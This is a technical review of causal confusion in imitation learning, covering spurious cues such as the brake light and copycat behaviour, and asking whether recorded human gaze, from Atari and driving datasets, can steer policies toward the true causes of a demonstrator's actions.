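# Using human gaze to reduce causal confusion in imitation learning

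## How an imitating policy learns the wrong cue

Imitation learning is a machine learning method that trains a program to do a task from recordings of someone doing it. Engineers use it for robot arms, driving software and game-playing agents, largely because showing a task is often easier than writing a formula to score it. The trained program, or policy, takes in an observation such as a camera image and outputs an action such as a turn of the wheel. These policies are prone to causal confusion, which means they act on a spurious cue, something that accompanied the demonstrator's actions without causing them. They then fail when the cue and the correct action no longer occur together. Several research groups have tried to correct this by recording where the demonstrator looks, but whether that can work depends on how the confusion arises.

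### Copying actions

The plainest method is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The data are N pairs of an observation $o_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the demonstrator took there. Training looks for the policy π with the smallest average error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\pi(o_i), a_i)$$

The penalty ℓ is usually cross-entropy when the actions are discrete, like the buttons of a game controller, and squared error when they are continuous, like a steering angle. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025), which proposes one of the gaze methods, gives the loss in this form. The loss doesn't depend on why the demonstrator chose an action, so the policy can lower it by using any image feature that helps predict the action, whether a pedestrian or a dashboard light.

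Relying on the wrong cue does little harm in most supervised learning, because a correlation in the training data usually holds in the test data too. But unlike a program that labels photographs, a policy influences its next input, since steering left changes what the camera shows a moment later. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator met can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. Roughly, each step carries a chance ε of a first mistake, which can take the policy somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it may be wrong for all the remaining steps. With ε at 1% and T at 100, the bound is 100 mistakes, or one at every step, compared with an expected total of one if errors were independent. The paper's remedy, DAgger,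 runs the partly trained policy, has the expert label the states it reaches with the right actions, adds those labels to the data and trains again.

The quadratic bound is less general than people long assumed. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the shortfall grows at most linearly with the number of steps if the expert is deterministic, the policy uses the same parameters at every step, training uses the logarithmic loss, and the policy class includes the expert's policy. But they say the assumptions of current theory are too coarse to explain the instabilities seen in practice, and they cite the causal-confusion experiments as an example.

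### The brake light

Those experiments come from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which opens with an illustration. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training loss, but only model B drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and model A has learned to brake only when the light is on. The extra information made model A drive worse because it learned to treat an effect of braking as the cause.

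In de Haan and colleagues' causal graph, the observation at time t consists of several variables, only some of which affect the expert's action. They call the rest nuisance variables. The brake light is one, since switching it on and off by hand would not change what the driver does. The previous observation and action, together written Z, affect all the variables in the current observation. A nuisance variable can therefore correlate closely with the expert's action, because both depend on Z. In the recordings, Z comes from the expert's behaviour. Once the policy is in control, Z comes from the policy's own behaviour and the correlation can break down, while the true causes still affect the action as before.

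Suppose 1,000 recorded frames contain 25 periods of braking, each 12 frames long. A pedestrian detector working on the windscreen view agrees with the driver's action in 90% of frames. The indicator shows the state of the brake one frame earlier, so it matches the action in 95% of frames and is wrong only in the 25 where the driver starts to brake and the 25 where the driver releases the brake. A learner allowed only one cue picks the indicator. On the road, the car starts with the brake and indicator off, so the policy does not brake, the indicator stays off, and the car never brakes. This policy would still score 95% on new recordings of the human driver. A learner that can use only the windscreen view has twice the training error but drives better, because if it misses a pedestrian in one frame it will probably detect them in the next, unless the detector's errors come in long runs.

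Giving the learner both cues does not solve the problem. Suppose the detector errs equally often whether the indicator is on or off. Among the frames with the indicator off and a pedestrian reported, the driver brakes in about 22 and does not brake in about 68, because false alarms during ordinary driving outnumber the moments when braking begins. A policy that takes the more likely action still does not brake. It would brake in such cases only if the detector were right in more than 96.4% of frames.

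### Planted cues and a driving game

To test for the effect, de Haan and colleagues planted the previous action as a cue in the policy's input. They used MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In MountainCar and Hopper, they added the previous action to the list of numbers the policy receives, without marking which number it was. In the Atari games, they drew a symbol for it on the screen. The comparison policies had the same architecture and demonstrations, but received random noise in place of the previous action in MountainCar and Hopper, and the unaltered screen in the Atari games.

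All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. Policies without the cue earned rewards that approached the expert's as the data grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed altogether. In Pong, the policy with the planted cue had the lower validation loss but played worse, so selecting by validation loss would have picked the wrong policy. The demonstrators were agents trained by reinforcement learning, not people, and the cue was extremely obvious. The experiment shows that the failure can happen, but it doesn't measure how often it happens with cues nobody planted. Gaze researchers have nonetheless adopted the Atari version as a test.

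For a more realistic case, de Haan and colleagues quote results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). Wang and colleagues trained policies on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the expert. Each policy received a front-camera image and an overhead plan of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, and in some versions the plan also showed the car's recent path. They ran each policy ten times in each of eight unfamiliar places, and the game's AI took over whenever the car got stuck. De Haan and colleagues quote the results with and without the recent path for plans that turn with the car. The results for plans with north always at the top show the same pattern.

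| Plan view | Car's past path | Perplexity on held-out data | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | not shown | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| Turns with the car | shown | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| North at the top | not shown | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |
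| North at the top | shown | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |

"Perplexity" here is a negative log-likelihood, so it can fall below 1, and lower is better. Policies that saw the past path predicted the expert more accurately but drove about half as far, or less, before needing help. The ranges for collisions overlap. Wang and colleagues attributed the result to overfitting but did not check what the policies were relying on. De Haan and colleagues call it strong evidence of causal confusion, which is a slightly stronger claim than the figures support.

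In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) identify the wrong cue as the car's speed. Their policies drove in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and received speed as an input. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary, so low speed predicts no acceleration. The researchers had not added this correlation to the data. The cloned policies stopped too often and had trouble setting off again.

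### Is it really about causes?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that these failures occur but argue that confounding does not cause them. A confounder in the strict sense is a hidden common cause, they say, whereas the previous state and action are recorded in the data and available to the learner. With unlimited data covering every situation and a model flexible enough to represent the expert, cloning would learn the right policy. They attribute the failures to a shift in inputs between training and use, which occurs because the policy's actions affect its later inputs, and to having too little data or too limited a model to cope with that shift. They also report that cloning gave reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different models when they repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found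 it weak.

The invented numbers above fit this account rather well, because a learner with a perfect detector would have had no reason to use the light. But detectors are imperfect and data are limited, so the failure occurs whichever name we give it. The dispute matters more for judging remedies. If Spencer and colleagues are right, more varied data or a better model might help as much as any signal about causes, so researchers need to compare the gain from gaze with the gains from those remedies.

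### What the 2019 remedy costs

De Haan and colleagues first asked whether the recordings alone could reveal the causes. In MountainCar, the two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the planted cue shared 0.654, which was more than the first cause shared. The standard statistical test measures how much information a variable adds once the past is known. By that measure, all three variables fell below 0.03 bits because the past almost determines the present, so the test would have rejected the causes along with the cue. The information needed to identify the causes therefore has to come from outside the recordings.

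"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" proposes a remedy with two stages. The first trains a single network to cover every possible causal graph. If the observation has n variables, and each may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs, and each graph G can be written as a string of n ones and zeros. For each training example, the method draws G at random, replaces the variables that G excludes with zeros, and gives the network the result along with G. After training, fixing G turns the network into the policy for that graph.

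The second stage chooses the graph G, either by asking an expert or by running trials. In the first case, the expert says what to do in the states where the candidate policies disagree most, and the method favours the graphs whose policies match those answers. In the second, the method repeatedly picks a graph, runs its policy for an episode and records the total reward. It then fits a linear model with one weight per variable to learn which variables go with high reward, so it doesn't have to try all 2ⁿ graphs.

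In MountainCar and Hopper, the trial runs led to the correct graph and recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes. For the Atari games, a separate network, a variational autoencoder, first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered scores even without a planted cue. Relative to these lower scores, trial runs recovered the lost reward in Pong and UpNDown. Expert queries did not help in any of the Atari games.

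The method also needs each variable to stand for one thing. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled MountainCar's variables so that each mixed causes with the cue, the reward dropped from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Camera images make the method much harder to apply. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) has 153,600 image features, too many to visit every graph. Trial runs in a real car would also mean letting confused policies drive. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for both expert queries and rewards by varying the state in which each demonstration starts, but it still needs separated variables and was tested on two small control problems.

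Robot policies have changed since 2019, and the fault now tends to be milder. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that policies with access to past observations no longer collapse if they predict many future actions at once (50 instead of 10 in one test), though they still perform well below a policy that receives the true state of the task. They also found that an added training signal can hurt performance, even when it is relevant to the task. For a task of entering a password on buttons, they trained the network to report how many buttons the robot had already pressed, which it needs to know to choose the next one. Accuracy on unseen expert recordings rose, but the success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. *Workspace Models* (2026) still lists causal confusion among the obstacles to giving robots a memory, along with the copycat problem, in which a policy repeats its own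 last action. In driving, according to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), a policy can reach competitive scores using only the car's own status and its navigation commands.

### Where the demonstrator looks

About three times a second, human eyes make a saccade, a jump to a new place that lasts some 20 to 50 milliseconds. Between saccades they rest in a fixation, which lasts 200 to 300 milliseconds on average. People take in useful visual detail only during fixations, and vision is sharp only in the central 2° of the visual field, according to the review *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*. People therefore have to look directly at whatever they need to see in detail. *Just-in-time* (Keshava, Nosrat Nezami and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier studies of people making tea and sandwiches, in which nearly all fixations served the task and landed on an object about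 600 milliseconds before the hand began to use it. In the paper's own experiment, people sorted objects on a virtual shelf, a task with no familiar routine, and again looked at each object just as they needed it.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore propose using gaze as a sign of what the demonstrator is acting on. An eye tracker records it during the demonstration, so the demonstrator has no further questions to answer, and training steers the policy towards the same parts of the image. The argument depends on the assumption that the demonstrator's gaze would stay the same if the spurious cue changed, as it would for a driver who watches the road and ignores the brake light.

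## Deciding whether gaze can help with a given spurious cue

Banayeeanzade and colleagues turn that assumption into a short proof that a policy trained on gaze can ignore spurious cues. They sort everything that shapes an image into two sets of variables. The causal factors S are those an optimal driver needs in order to choose an action, such as the colour of a traffic light. The confounding variables T are all the others, such as the brake light on the dashboard and the shapes of nearby buildings. A policy π is robust if changing T alone never changes how it responds to the resulting observation o:

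$$P(\pi(o) \mid do(S=s, T=t)) = P(\pi(o) \mid do(S=s, T=t'))$$

This must hold for all values s, t and t′. The "do" marks an intervention, in which someone sets the variables to those values instead of waiting for them to occur. An intervention can create a situation where the brake light is on while the road is clear. Recordings seldom show this situation, so they provide little evidence of how a policy would act in it.

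### The proof and its conditions

The assumption about gaze has the same form. Let g be the gaze map, an image-sized grid of weights that is high where the person looked. Then changing T alone must not change g:

$$P(g \mid do(s,t)) = P(g \mid do(s,t'))$$

An encoder ψ turns the image into an internal representation, and a second network f turns that representation into an action, so the policy is π(o) = f(ψ(o)). A gaze predictor φ outputs the gaze map from the same representation, so g = φ(ψ(o)). The proposition is that the policy is robust if the gaze assumption holds and φ is invertible. When φ is invertible, φ⁻¹ recovers the representation from the gaze map, so the action is f(φ⁻¹(g)) and depends only on g. Since changing T doesn't change the distribution of g, it doesn't change the distribution of the action either.

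The algebra is right, but the result depends mostly on φ being invertible, which is a very strong condition. If φ is invertible, the policy can use nothing about the scene except where the person looked. A driver watching a traffic light may produce the same gaze map whether the light is red or green, and a policy that depends only on the map would have to act the same in both cases. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that an encoder that kept only gaze information would be robust and still choose bad actions, and that a policy that always outputs the same action also meets their definition. They want the encoder to keep more information than it needs to predict gaze, so in practice φ isn't invertible.

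The guarantee does not hold without invertibility. For example, an encoder could output both the gaze map and the state of the brake light. If the gaze predictor uses the map, it is always right, even if the action network uses the light. The gaze assumption then holds fully, but the policy brakes only when the light is on, like model A in de Haan and colleagues' illustration. Training on gaze may make such a policy less likely, but only experiments can show by how much.

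The equation g = φ(ψ(o)) must also hold after the intervention, when the light and the pedestrian no longer appear together, but it can be tested only on the recorded frames during training. In those frames, the brake light helps predict gaze as well as action, because a driver who is braking is usually looking at whatever made them brake. A gaze predictor can therefore learn to rely on the same spurious cue as the policy.

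Using gaze this way assumes that experts look at what affects their actions. According to Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2023), in *Understanding and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze*, both the task and involuntary attraction to conspicuous things guide drivers' eyes. Only task-driven looking supports the assumption, since a flashing warning lamp can draw the eye without affecting what the driver does. Banayeeanzade and colleagues accept that experts get distracted and discarded the episodes in which they judged this had happened.

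### What looking and not looking tell us

For gaze to help, drivers have to look at the causes of their actions as well as ignore everything else. A driver who only stared at the horizon would ignore the spurious cue, but the recording would be useless. Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, call being looked at a "sufficient (but not necessary)" condition for importance. Something can be important without being looked at because people can attend to it without looking at it, and can act on what they remember from an earlier glance.

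Their evidence comes from 100 images from each of six Atari games. For each image, they compared a gaze map, predicted by a model of human players, with a map of what mattered to an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Their measure, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is high when the agent neglects places where people look. In all six games, the gaze map agreed best with the map from the agent trained on that game. For Asterix, that agent's divergence was 1.72, compared with 3.13 to 14.61 for agents trained on other games, but for Phoenix it was 3.55, compared with 3.59 for the next-closest agent. This test is easy to pass because the other agents' maps came from different screens. In Breakout, the agent also attended to parts of the screen that the gaze map left out.

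A person's gaze on something doesn't seem sufficient to show that it is relevant. Kotseruba and Tsotsos re-examined DR(eye)VE, a dataset of six hours of real driving by eight people in eye-tracking glasses, and found that nearly 3% of fixations went to the speedometer, the mirrors and passengers. A look at a passenger has little to do with steering. Gaze still suggests relevance, but things a driver doesn't look at may also be relevant.

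The asymmetry creates a dilemma in designing a training method. Saran and colleagues' loss penalises a network for neglecting areas where people looked, but has no direct penalty for attending elsewhere. This protects causes the player noticed without looking at them, but it also lets a policy attend to both the pedestrian and the brake light. Banayeeanzade and colleagues' loss also discourages activity where nobody looked, which reduces reliance on the brake light more directly but may suppress a real cause that the player didn't look at.

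How much gaze helps depends on where the spurious cue is relative to the real cause. The cue may be in another part of the image, in a place the driver also looks at, or in the change from one frame to the next. Sometimes the real cause is missing from the policy's input.

### A cue away from the cause

Gaze is well suited to the brake-light cue. The driver watches a pedestrian through the windscreen, so the gaze map has high values there and low values over the dashboard. Making the policy rely more on the windscreen region has roughly the same effect as masking the dashboard, as de Haan and colleagues did for model B. But with gaze, no engineer has to know in advance which part of the image to mask, and the emphasised region moves with the scene.

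The policy's error on recordings may rise while its driving improves, as in the invented example of 1,000 frames. An engineer who judged the gaze method by prediction error would reject it, because the benefit is visible only when the policy is run.

Even here, a gaze map doesn't fully block information from the rest of the image. Most of these policies use convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image in several layers. Each location in the last layer depends on a patch of the original image that can be quite wide. Information about the light may therefore reach a location the driver did look at, especially if the two are close together.

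The assumption that demonstrators don't look at the cue is also most plausible in this case. In the Atari tests with a planted cue, it may hold automatically because the players may never have seen the symbol.

### A cue in a place the driver looks at

Suppose most of the slow vehicles in a set of recordings are lorries. The driver brakes because the gap is closing, but the policy learns to brake for large flat rear doors. The driver's gaze would rest on the lorry whether the gap or the doors prompted the braking. A gaze map has one weight per location, so it can't separate the lorry's distance from its shape.

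The speedometer is harder still, because drivers look at it for good reason. Codevilla and colleagues gave their policies the car's speed because a network can't otherwise learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed. But the policies also learned from speed a spurious link between standing still and staying still, which left their cars stuck. Using gaze to give the speedometer high weight would support both uses. Their system also takes speed as a number separate from the image, so a gaze map wouldn't affect it.

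Three methods can improve cloned driving without an eye tracker. Codevilla and colleagues trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image as well as to drive. Both tasks share one image encoder, which pushes the encoder to pick up visible signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space and traffic lights, and makes the policy less dependent on the speed input. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes the other two methods, which vary the data. Engineers can add side cameras, whose images look like those from a car on an unusual path, or disturb the car during recording so that the data include recoveries.

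One could also edit the gaze data. Kotseruba and Tsotsos deleted fixations on the speedometer and passengers because they judged these glances irrelevant to the scene outside. Deleting them keeps them from distorting the map, but the knowledge of what is relevant then comes from the annotators rather than the gaze.

### A cue spread over time

The brake light shows what the driver did a moment ago. Even without the light, a policy that receives several recent frames can compare them to infer its last action and then repeat it, which is known as the copycat problem.

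In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) illustrate the copycat problem with a recording of a car that waits at a red light and sets off when the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the last action is wrong in only one frame of the recording, but it never sets off when it drives the car itself. They expect the problem wherever successive expert actions are strongly correlated and past actions are easy to recover from past observations.

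To look for it, they trained policies on six simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. The policies' input was the joint positions at the current and previous steps, without velocities. They then measured how well a small network could predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The prediction error for the cloned policy was about a third of that for the expert in HalfCheetah and less than a thirtieth in Humanoid. Policies whose actions were more predictable, relative to the expert's, tended to earn less reward.

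Their remedy sets two networks against each other. An encoder E compresses the observations into a representation $e_t$, from which a decoder F predicts the expert's action $a_t$. An adversary D tries to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the representation, and E learns to prevent it. Removing everything about the previous action would go too far, since the current action is often the same. So D also receives the current action, and E gains nothing by hiding what the two actions share. The full objective is:

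$$\min_{E,F}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F(e_t),a_t) + \lambda\, KL(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)) - \alpha\,\ell(D(\mu_{e_t},a_t),a_{t-1})\big]$$

The middle term is an information bottleneck. E outputs the mean $\mu_{e_t}$ and spread of a distribution, F receives a random sample from it, and the penalty grows as the distribution departs from standard noise. This discourages E from passing on anything F doesn't need. The weights λ and α set the strength of the two added terms.

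The table gives the average reward per episode over five training runs, with standard deviations.

| Task | Cloning, one observation | Cloning, two observations | Adversary and bottleneck | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 ± 148 | 1750 ± 146 | 2150 ± 34 | 2348 ± 5 |
| Hopper | 275 ± 40 | 293 ± 83 | 1086 ± 262 | 1780 ± 0 |
| Humanoid | 587 ± 58 | 565 ± 80 | 671 ± 61 | 4963 ± 47 |
| Reacher | −79 ± 5 | −64 ± 4 | −54 ± 4 | −10 ± 0 |
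| Walker2d | 363 ± 86 | 592 ± 124 | 1296 ± 288 | 2428 ± 2 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 ± 36 | 820 ± 60 | 1250 ± 42 | 1336 ± 4 |

Wen and colleagues also checked whether their policies relied less on the previous action, which rewards alone can't show. In Hopper, a network given the current action and the plain clone's representation could recover the previous action with an error of 0.38 thousandths. For the policy trained with the adversary alone, the error rose to 5.97 thousandths, about the same as the 5.00 thousandths from knowing only the current action, so its representation held almost no extra information about the past. That policy predicted the expert's unseen actions with ten times the plain clone's error, but earned more than twice the reward.

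DAgger, which asks the expert for corrections, did far better than the adversarial method, reaching 2170 in Walker2d and −15 in Reacher after 1,000 queries. Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement yet from the adversarial method on tasks with images, the kind where gaze would apply.

A gaze map doesn't fill that gap. If the driver watches the car ahead, the map keeps that car in every frame, and the change in its apparent size between frames still reveals what the driver has been doing. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that their method isn't designed for the copycat problem and leave temporal cues to future work. Using a single frame removes the cue but has a drawback, which the table shows for HalfCheetah. Even so, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports that the vast majority of imitation policies use no memory, or only one or two frames, because of causal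 confusion.

Sobol Mark and colleagues describe other remedies that work on timing directly, by giving extra weight to the frames in which the expert's action changes sharply, such as the one where the light turns green. They warn that long histories contain other irrelevant patterns, so removing the previous action may not be enough. A record of when the driver's eyes moved to the traffic light might help find the important frames, but this would use the timing of gaze and not its position on a map.

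The newest evidence suggests that long histories are less harmful than earlier work implied. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into a sequence of actions. They varied the task, the amount of data, the network and the length of the history. With a suitable network, a longer history did no harm in a simple lifting task. In two harder tasks, pushing a T-shaped block and one called "square", it lowered success when the policy had half the usual number of demonstrations, but the drop shrank as they added data. A transformer network used in earlier work failed badly in many of the same tests, which may partly explain why long histories have a bad reputation. When data were scarce, training one policy on a mixture of history lengths raised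 success to 1.25 to 2 times that of the best policy trained only on long histories.

Agarwal and colleagues suspect overfitting to limited data. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) had ruled that out because a copycat policy also has low error on held-out recordings. The two views may not conflict much, since held-out recordings contain as few changes of action as the training data, and errors at those changes barely affect the average. Agarwal and colleagues did not measure reliance on past actions, and they say that rigorous work on causal confusion in diffusion policies remains to be done. But their results fit Spencer and colleagues' view that data and model choice account for much of the trouble. For a cue spread over time, it is better to start with the data and the choice of model than with an eye tracker.

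### A cause the policy cannot see

A driver about to change lanes sees a car in the mirror and waits. If the policy receives only the forward camera's view, nothing in its input explains the wait, and it will learn to wait for whatever in that view happened to coincide with the wait. Spencer and colleagues reserve the term "confounding" for hidden causes like this one. More data from the same camera won't fix the problem. When an expert acts on something the learner can't observe, it is generally impossible to identify the expert's policy without further assumptions, according to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026). The method in that work assumes, among other things, that the hidden influence adds to the action, which is a better description of wind pushing on a car than of a driver reacting to the mirror.

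Gaze can at least show that the driver looked elsewhere. In DR(eye)VE, a camera on the roof filmed the scene while the glasses tracked the driver's eyes. When drivers looked through a side window or over a shoulder, their gaze often fell outside the roof camera's view. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found such fixations in nearly all safety-critical situations, such as intersections, although turns and lane changes took up less than 7% of the frames. In the original dataset, these fixations were either put in the wrong place in the scene or dropped. Kotseruba and Tsotsos moved them to the edge of the image, which preserves the direction of gaze.

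That fix is sensible for predicting where drivers look, but it can mislead a policy. When a driver looks at a car approaching from beyond the left edge of the image, the edge itself may show a hedge or a parked van, and a policy trained to attend there could learn a new spurious cue. The fixations are more useful as a warning. If drivers keep looking outside the camera's view before a manoeuvre, the engineer can add a camera on that side or leave those frames out of the gaze training.

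The alternative is to limit what the person sees. In *GazeAct* (2026), a dataset of robot manipulation, operators steer the robot while watching its camera feed, and an eye tracker records their gaze on that feed. Banayeeanzade and colleagues told their participants to look only at the monitor. Even then, the person may see more than the policy does. In that study, Atari players saw the game at full-screen resolution, but the policy received grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, which could lack a detail that a player acted on.

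### Gaze when a person takes over

Demonstrations have a weakness in all these cases because the spurious cue and the cause of the demonstrator's action occur together. One may occur without the other when a policy is driving and a person has to take over, and the person's gaze just before the takeover could indicate what the policy missed. DAgger's strong results above also suggest that corrections of this kind are valuable.

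Researchers have recorded gaze at takeovers, but for other purposes. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) assessed how well people wearing eye-tracking glasses took control in nine scenarios in a simulator. In robotics, *Real-Time Detection of Robot Failures Using Gaze Dynamics in Collaborative Tasks* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2025) tracked the eyes of 26 people solving puzzles with a robot and used their gaze to detect the robot's failures. No published study appears to have trained a driving or robot policy on takeovers with recorded gaze.

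The large collections from real roads don't yet make this possible. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) has 16,446 takeovers with road video and the car's signals, but no recording of the driver's eyes. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 1,793 takeovers with cabin video, from which software can estimate head pose and gaze, but no dedicated eye tracking. When models had to predict upcoming takeovers without the driver's own inputs, they did little better than the base rate. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that precise eye tracking might do better, but it would have to cover the right moment. In Wang and Zhou's data, drivers had begun to brake or steer before the system disengaged in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved either action, so the useful gaze comes before the disengagement that the car logs.

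## Recording gaze in Atari and driving, and turning it into maps

Researchers have no gaze-tracked takeovers to train on, so they use gaze from ordinary demonstrations. To train a policy, they need the image, the action and the gaze of the person who acted, from the same moment. Several well-known gaze datasets either have no actions or pair one person's actions with another's gaze. Researchers can still use these datasets to train a network to predict where people look, and some methods use these predictions in place of recorded gaze.

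### Atari players

*Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) contains 117 hours of play by four amateur players across 20 games, with 7.9 million actions and 329 million usable gaze samples. An eye tracker sampled the players' gaze 1,000 times a second. They sat 78.7 cm from a screen that filled about 45° of their view horizontally and 28° vertically. They played for 15 minutes at a time and then rested for at least as long.

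The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key. If the player held the key down, the game ran at 20 frames a second, a third of its normal speed. Zhang and colleagues chose this mode mainly because people take 250 to 300 milliseconds to react. In their example from Breakout at normal speed, the player moves the paddle left 287 milliseconds after the frame that prompted the move. By then the game has advanced 17 frames, so the recording pairs "left" with the wrong image. Pausing also gives players time to look at everything they need to see. In Frostbite, a player needed one fixation and 217 milliseconds to decide what to do in a simple position, but several eye movements and 1,158 milliseconds in a complicated one.

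Zhang and colleagues' claim that this mode ensures that images and actions match at every step seems too strong. Their totals average 53 milliseconds per action, barely more than the 50 milliseconds when a key is held down, so the players must have let the game run most of the time. At that speed, a reaction still takes five or six frames, so some mismatch probably remains wherever a player released a key late.

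Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded a new dataset of 1,160 minutes of play across 15 games. The games ran at 10 to 20 frames a second, depending on the player's comfort, and a tracker under the monitor followed the player's eyes from 65 cm away. They kept only episodes in which the player did better than the best policies trained by reinforcement learning. They made their own dataset because plain cloning had scored poorly on Atari-HEAD in their early experiments, and they thought the reason might be that its players were not good enough.

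The published scores give that explanation little support. In eight of the 20 games, the Atari-HEAD players' scores were comparable to the world record or better. Of the 11 games that appear in both sets, plain cloning did better on the older set in six and on the newer set in five, based on the cloning scores in the supplement to *Atari-HEAD*. In Road Runner, it scored 28,311 on the older set and 13,118 on the newer one, but in Breakout it scored 1.3 on the older set and 6.8 on the newer one. The comparison is rough, because the networks and test rules differed and Atari-HEAD has over four times as much play per game. The newer set may well be better per minute of play, but weak players are an unlikely reason.

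### Drivers in a simulator

For driving, Banayeeanzade and colleagues used CARLA, the simulator in which Codevilla and colleagues had found cars trained by imitation that would not start moving. They picked ten varied tasks from the 44 in the Bench2Drive benchmark, choosing those that seemed most likely to produce causal confusion, and recorded 20 demonstrations of each. The 200 drives total 71 minutes and average about 21 seconds each. Every frame has a camera image of 320 by 180 pixels, a gaze point, and the steering, throttle and brake. The researchers discarded any drive with a collision or an unfinished route.

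This dataset has everything needed to train a policy, but it is small. The researchers chose tasks where they expected causal confusion, so gains on those tasks may overstate how much gaze would help in everyday driving.

For *AEGIS* (2025), Zhuang, Wang and colleagues recorded 600 minutes of driving in the CARLA simulator. Their 20 participants wore a virtual-reality headset with a built-in eye tracker and drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Each drove the same six scenarios of about five minutes, such as following a car that may brake suddenly or turning left across traffic. The starting conditions were also the same for everyone, so the researchers could compare where different people looked in the same situation. *CoCAtt* (2021) also describes a simulator dataset in which participants drove the car themselves, though Zhuang and colleagues report that it covers only 11 people and about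 17,000 frames. Researchers have made similar recordings with DReyeVR, a virtual-reality driving simulator based on CARLA.

### Real roads and videos of them

DR(eye)VE is the main gaze dataset recorded in real cars. *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (Palazzi, Abati and colleagues, 2017) describes its 74 five-minute drives by seven men and one woman, in towns, in the countryside and on motorways, by day and by night. The data include gaze, video from a roof camera, and the car's position, speed and course, but not steering or pedal inputs. One could estimate braking and turning from speed and course, but testing a policy trained on those estimates would still require a realistic simulation of those streets.

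Real driving is also mostly uneventful. *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports an average of one car and 0.04 pedestrians per frame in DR(eye)VE. The researchers built their own dataset, BDD-A, from 1,232 dashboard videos of drivers braking in busy places, each cut to ten seconds. In a laboratory, 45 people with driving experience each watched 200 clips while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They imagined being driving instructors in the passenger seat and pressed a key whenever they would have warned the student. At least four people watched each clip, and the researchers merged their gaze into one map per frame.

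BDD-A has some information about actions because the original dashboard videos include sensor measurements from the cars. But the gaze comes from people who watched the videos, not from the driver who took the actions. If a viewer notices a pedestrian whom the driver missed, the map marks the pedestrian even though the driver didn't respond. Viewers may also look for the cause only after seeing the car brake.

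Xia and colleagues argue that gaze recorded in the laboratory still has advantages. One driver can look at only one place at a time, and sometimes looks at trees or buildings. Merging several viewers' gaze captures more of what matters and reduces the effect of stray glances. They showed viewers 200 clips from DR(eye)VE and found that the laboratory maps marked significantly more of the cars, pedestrians and cyclists than the drivers' own maps did. In an online test, 32 participants chose the laboratory map as closer to where a good driver would look in 71% of 736 trials. But the test compared one driver's gaze with a group's, so the result may be due to the number of people as well as the setting.

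Palazzi and colleagues chose real cars because mental load is lower in controlled experiments, which changes where people look. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road datasets, a laboratory can't fully reproduce how drivers respond in traffic, and gaze shows where people looked, not where they should have looked for safety. The driver's own gaze is more relevant to causal confusion because the aim is to find out what this driver acted on, though the viewers' gaze is better evidence of what deserved attention.

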